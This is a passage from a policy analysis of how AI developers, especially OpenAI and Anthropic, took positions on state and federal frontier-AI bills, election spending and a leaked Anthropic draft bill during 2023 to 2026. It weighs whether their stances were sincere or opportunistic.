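The pattern is clearest in when the companies took their positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 1047 when a veto was a real possibility, and SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while the result was open and praised SB 53 and the RAISE Act once their passage was secure. It supported SB 315 earlier than usual, though the outcome may already have been clear.

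The later rows list no opposition, but the industry hadn't necessarily changed its mind. SB 53 and its successors are much milder than SB 1047, and companies had found another way to fight state laws. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ten-year ban on state AI legislation. Amodei argued publicly against the ban.

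### Money for elections

Political spending shows what companies and their leaders want from legislators in general. The largest AI political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the group planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to help candidates who favour lighter regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife helped launch it and committed $50 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

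In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety rules. Leading the Future had a budget of more than six times that amount. In 2025, Meta created its own committees for state elections, starting with $20 million for California.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated his own money, which the company doesn't control. But he was one of three people who signed the 2023 post asking for an international authority, and he later paid for a campaign against the legislator who wrote a frontier-only law that OpenAI says it supports. This is some of the best evidence for the opportunistic reading of OpenAI's leadership, though not necessarily of everyone who works there. Anthropic's donation is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement, because it cost money and made enemies. It could still help Anthropic commercially if stricter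 rules hurt its rivals more.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI's position on federal rules has changed several times since Altman asked the Senate for licences in May 2023.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration its ideas for a national AI plan. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the company wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and offer a voluntary partnership instead. Companies that joined would have a single "front door" to federal agencies and an easier route to government contracts. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that state laws were overly burdensome and that China would benefit if American companies had to follow them. According to the R Street Institute, 741 state AI bills were pending at the time, so it was reasonable to worry about conflicting state rules. But most of those bills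 had nothing to do with frontier models, and OpenAI did not propose a binding federal rule to replace state laws.

Two months later, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He still opposed the idea when he visited Washington in June 2026. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wanted more money for testing at the Department of Commerce, and more specialists there in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Under this approach, officials could evaluate models but not block their release.

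On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, a week earlier. The company also endorsed four California bills on safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

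The endorsements came after all four bills had passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature. They may still have been useful, because his veto of SB 1047 shows that a bill can fail at this stage, but most of the political risk was over.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's September requests, which sounds like the approvals Altman had rejected in June. But in the post itself, Lehane uses "gate" only for a check that OpenAI ran on Astra before using it more widely inside the company. For federal law, he refers back to the June blueprint, which would not let officials block a release. So OpenAI's view of approvals probably hadn't changed since June, although it had moved from favoring voluntary rules in 2025 to favoring mandatory ones in 2026.

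The company's explanation accounts for part of this history. Models improved a great deal between March 2025 and September 2026, and someone comfortable with voluntary testing of the earlier ones could reasonably want binding rules for the later ones. But models also improved between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI went from wanting licences for the successors of GPT-4 to wanting a voluntary partnership for much stronger systems. A belief that more capable models call for stronger rules does not explain that change.

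Politics explains the earlier change better. Altman agreed with senators from both parties when they were talking about an AI agency in 2023, and with the new administration when it opposed regulation in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, public opinion had shifted again, and a company that expects a law anyway has good reason to help write it. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) links the September call to the summer's hacking incidents during model tests. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) adds that warnings from a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic had alarmed some members of Congress.

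Both explanations can be true, since the incidents were both evidence of new dangers and a political problem. Axios reports that Altman blamed Congress's long inaction on the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation. His own opposition to several of the available options was probably part of that difficulty.

The opportunistic reading best fits OpenAI's record through 2025. OpenAI opposed the most important frontier-only bill, asked for relief from state laws without a binding substitute, and praised other laws once they had passed. Its early signature of the EU Code and its support for the annual audits in Illinois fit this reading less well. In 2026 OpenAI also adopted the third view, that regional rules lead to global ones, but only for American state laws.

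Lehane wrote that OpenAI expects to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not name a bill. Its choice of bill will be a better test of the September statement, which will look much more sincere if OpenAI endorses a bill containing duties it dislikes while the vote is still in doubt.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had a better record than OpenAI until 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

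Congress already had a bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, with six sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte announced it on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft known as the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, considered that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

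Anthropic's draft would have worked as follows, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Department of Commerce and examine each developer and its models. The developer may pay them if the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe reports it to the department within 72 hours.
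3. If officials want to stop the model, they ask a federal court for an order and prove the danger themselves.
4. No other federal agency or official may suspend a model, and the bill overrides some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics objected to nearly every step. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

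Hashim also criticised the draft as rigid. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, and the states would lose their power to act, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. He credited Anthropic with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. But he thought the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law.

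Anthropic's explanation changed as the criticism grew. A spokesperson first told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Days later Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft only translated the company's June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out things Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which he called "not precise enough".

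In December, Amodei went further and, according to 凤凰网, took responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the text as something that looked like a complete bill, and making its preemption too broad. He reportedly had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to get a law passed. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the first statement's call for Congress to act on the draft's policies. It is also strange that he had not read a text that would have displaced the state laws Anthropic had worked for.

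Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the defence that the draft was only a starting point. He argues that people read a circulated bill as a statement of what its backers want, so he took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would be content with a compromise he finds unacceptable.

Amodei defends one controversial feature by arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless and approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a court will be more rigorous. A rule that sounds lenient may therefore turn out to be strict. This is a fair point about courts, and Anthropic had special reason to value them after the government restricted access to two of its models in June. But it doesn't explain why the court should weigh only the harm of blocking a model, or why officials should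 be unable to set standards for evaluators. A law could require an agency to justify its decisions without imposing either limit.

The draft was also weaker than the June proposal it was meant to put into law, in which Anthropic had suggested that the government be able to block a model that failed its tests. Under the draft, blocking a model would also have required proof of an imminent catastrophe. Hashim concludes that Anthropic, under attack from the government, had started to put its own protection first.

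Anthropic may have slowed another bill. In September, sources told Gold that a bill by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report by Punchbowl News that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal on hold. A company might hold up a bill because it thinks the bill is too strong, too weak or too broad in overriding state law, so the report doesn't count for or against Anthropic until the details are known.

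Anthropic's record fits the consistent reading better than that of any other large developer. It supported binding frontier rules before they were sure to pass, spent money on them, and fought attempts to remove state laws without a replacement. It has also mostly accepted European law, so the accusation that it supports global rules to escape regional ones barely applies. The leaked draft and the company's opposition in 2024 to enforcement before harm occurs do not fit this reading. Both would have limited the government's power to act early against a developer, the power an international inspectorate would most need.

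Amodei has now made promises that people can check. He says Anthropic will support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and rules that can delay or block an unsafe release. He also wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states may exceed, so a new draft that limits how strict state laws can be would break that promise.

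### The other five companies

Google's record is closest to the opportunistic reading. It tried to remove the EU's frontier tier in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to preempt state rules on frontier models. It did sign the EU Code, despite its complaints. Hassabis's plan for an American standards body that could eventually keep models off the market is stricter than anything Google had supported before. He may be more worried than the company's lobbyists. Google has not yet supported a bill to enact his plan.

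Microsoft's record fits the argument from scope fairly well. It proposed licences for highly capable models in May 2023, asked the EU to concentrate on the most capable ones, and signed the Code. Its resistance to independent experts in the AI Act fits less well, as does its reported lobbying for the ten-year ban on state laws, which would have stopped states from regulating frontier models along with everything else. Microsoft has also taken fewer public positions on individual American bills than OpenAI or Anthropic, so there is less evidence to judge it by.

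Meta is hard to accuse of inconsistency, because it has opposed strict frontier rules at nearly every level and has not campaigned for an international authority. The exception is its praise for SB 53, which required no concession because the law had already been signed. Critics can say that Meta is wrong about the risks or is protecting its business, but not that it supports international oversight to avoid regional rules.

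The charge also does not apply to Mistral. In 2023 it argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than models, and it did not ask for a global inspectorate. Less than two years later it signed the Code's safety chapter, which regulates models directly and so is hard to reconcile with that principle. It most likely signed for practical reasons, since it sells to European companies and governments that care whether their suppliers comply, and it had failed to keep the duties out of the law.

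xAI's choices fit the argument from scope almost perfectly: Musk supported a frontier-only bill, and the company signed only the frontier part of the EU Code. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers of all sizes publish information about their training data, which is at least not a frontier rule. Its own behaviour fits less well. In 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework and released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers normally publish. A company that believes frontier models need binding safety duties could have carried out those two without waiting for a law.
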